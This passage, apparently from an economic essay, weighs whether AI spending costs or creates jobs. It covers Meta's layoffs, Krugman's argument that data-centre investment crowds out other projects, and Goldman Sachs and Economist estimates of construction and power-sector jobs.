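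However, layoffs can pay for only a small part of such spending. If each employee cost Meta $300,000 a year, cutting the 14,000 positions would save $4.2 billion, about 3% of $135 billion. Dismissing all of its roughly 80,000 employees would save $24 billion, less than a fifth. Meta was also cutting back its virtual reality business and facing large legal penalties, so it had other reasons to save money.

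It is harder to tell how many other companies have cut jobs to pay for AI. Woollacott (2026), in *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments*, reports Gartner's finding that companies are funding many AI projects by cutting staff. Chapman (2026), in *Barclays is latest to redirect spending toward AI*, lists Barclays, which plans to cut 5,000 jobs, and the supermarket chain Kroger, which plans to cut 3,000 office jobs over three years. But Barclays attributed its cuts partly to efficiency "driven by AI", and Kroger's chief executive wrote about reducing duplicated work. Those explanations sound more like AI replacing workers than like Meta's need for cash.

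### Investment that goes elsewhere

The economist Paul Krugman makes a broader version of the argument, in which AI can reduce the demand for workers at companies that never use it. He contends that spending on data centres displaces other investment that would have employed far more people.

Krugman says the American economy has about $700,000 of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets per worker. At that ratio, the $8.2 billion cost of a large AI campus would support more than 10,000 jobs elsewhere, while the finished campus employs around 100 people. He cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres through 2032, and calculates from it that the money will employ roughly ten million fewer workers than it would have in other industries.

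Krugman doesn't expect unemployment to rise by ten million, because people would compete for the remaining jobs and accept lower pay.

The ten million figure depends on how much other investment the data centres displace. If half the money would otherwise have gone unspent or stayed abroad, the loss would be nearer five million jobs. Chips also last only a few years, so part of the $10 trillion will go on replacing equipment bought earlier in the period. The capital in use at any one time will therefore be less than the total spent, which reduces the number of jobs it could have supported elsewhere.

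Still, his argument reverses Hanke's reasoning. The more capital AI needs to do a given amount of work, the less is left to equip people in other industries. If developers found a way to do the same work with half the chips, AI would be cheaper and would displace less investment, unless customers responded by using twice as much of it.

### Jobs from the build-out

Building data centres has also created jobs. According to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI and 319,000 additional construction jobs connected with data centres. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* also covers jobs in power generation, jobs at AI start-ups and new AI roles at older companies. It estimates that AI has created about a million American jobs, compared with roughly 200,000 layoffs attributed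 to it since mid-2023.

Subtracting the layoffs from the new jobs doesn't give AI's net effect on employment. A company can stop hiring graduates without announcing a layoff, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers were losing ground mainly through reduced hiring. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, inflating the layoff count. The Economist thinks the new jobs more than make up for weaker back-office hiring as well as the layoffs, but that conclusion requires an estimate of how many people firms would have hired without AI.

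Most of the construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished. *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) reports that a large data centre can need thousands of workers during construction, far more than it employs afterwards. Some construction workers will move to the next project, and the power industry may need them too. Goldman Sachs expects that meeting electricity demand will require about 500,000 more American workers by 2030.

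The new jobs also may not suit the people who need them. An accounting graduate who can't find an office job would have to retrain to become an electrician, and may have to move. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that advertisements for data-centre jobs rose sharply between June 2024 and June 2026, while advertisements for other technology jobs and for jobs overall fell.

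The construction figures do not refute Krugman either. If companies had built factories or apartment blocks instead of data centres, they would have hired electricians too, and the finished factories would have employed more people than the data centres do. Refuting him would require evidence that the data centres added to total investment instead of replacing other projects.

The build-out jobs exist because AI is expensive to supply. Ten big technology companies placed 71% of the data-centre job advertisements in the first part of 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, so much of this hiring depends on a few companies continuing to spend. If the bubble that Hanke warns of burst, or if AI came to need far fewer chips, construction workers would be among the first to lose their jobs.
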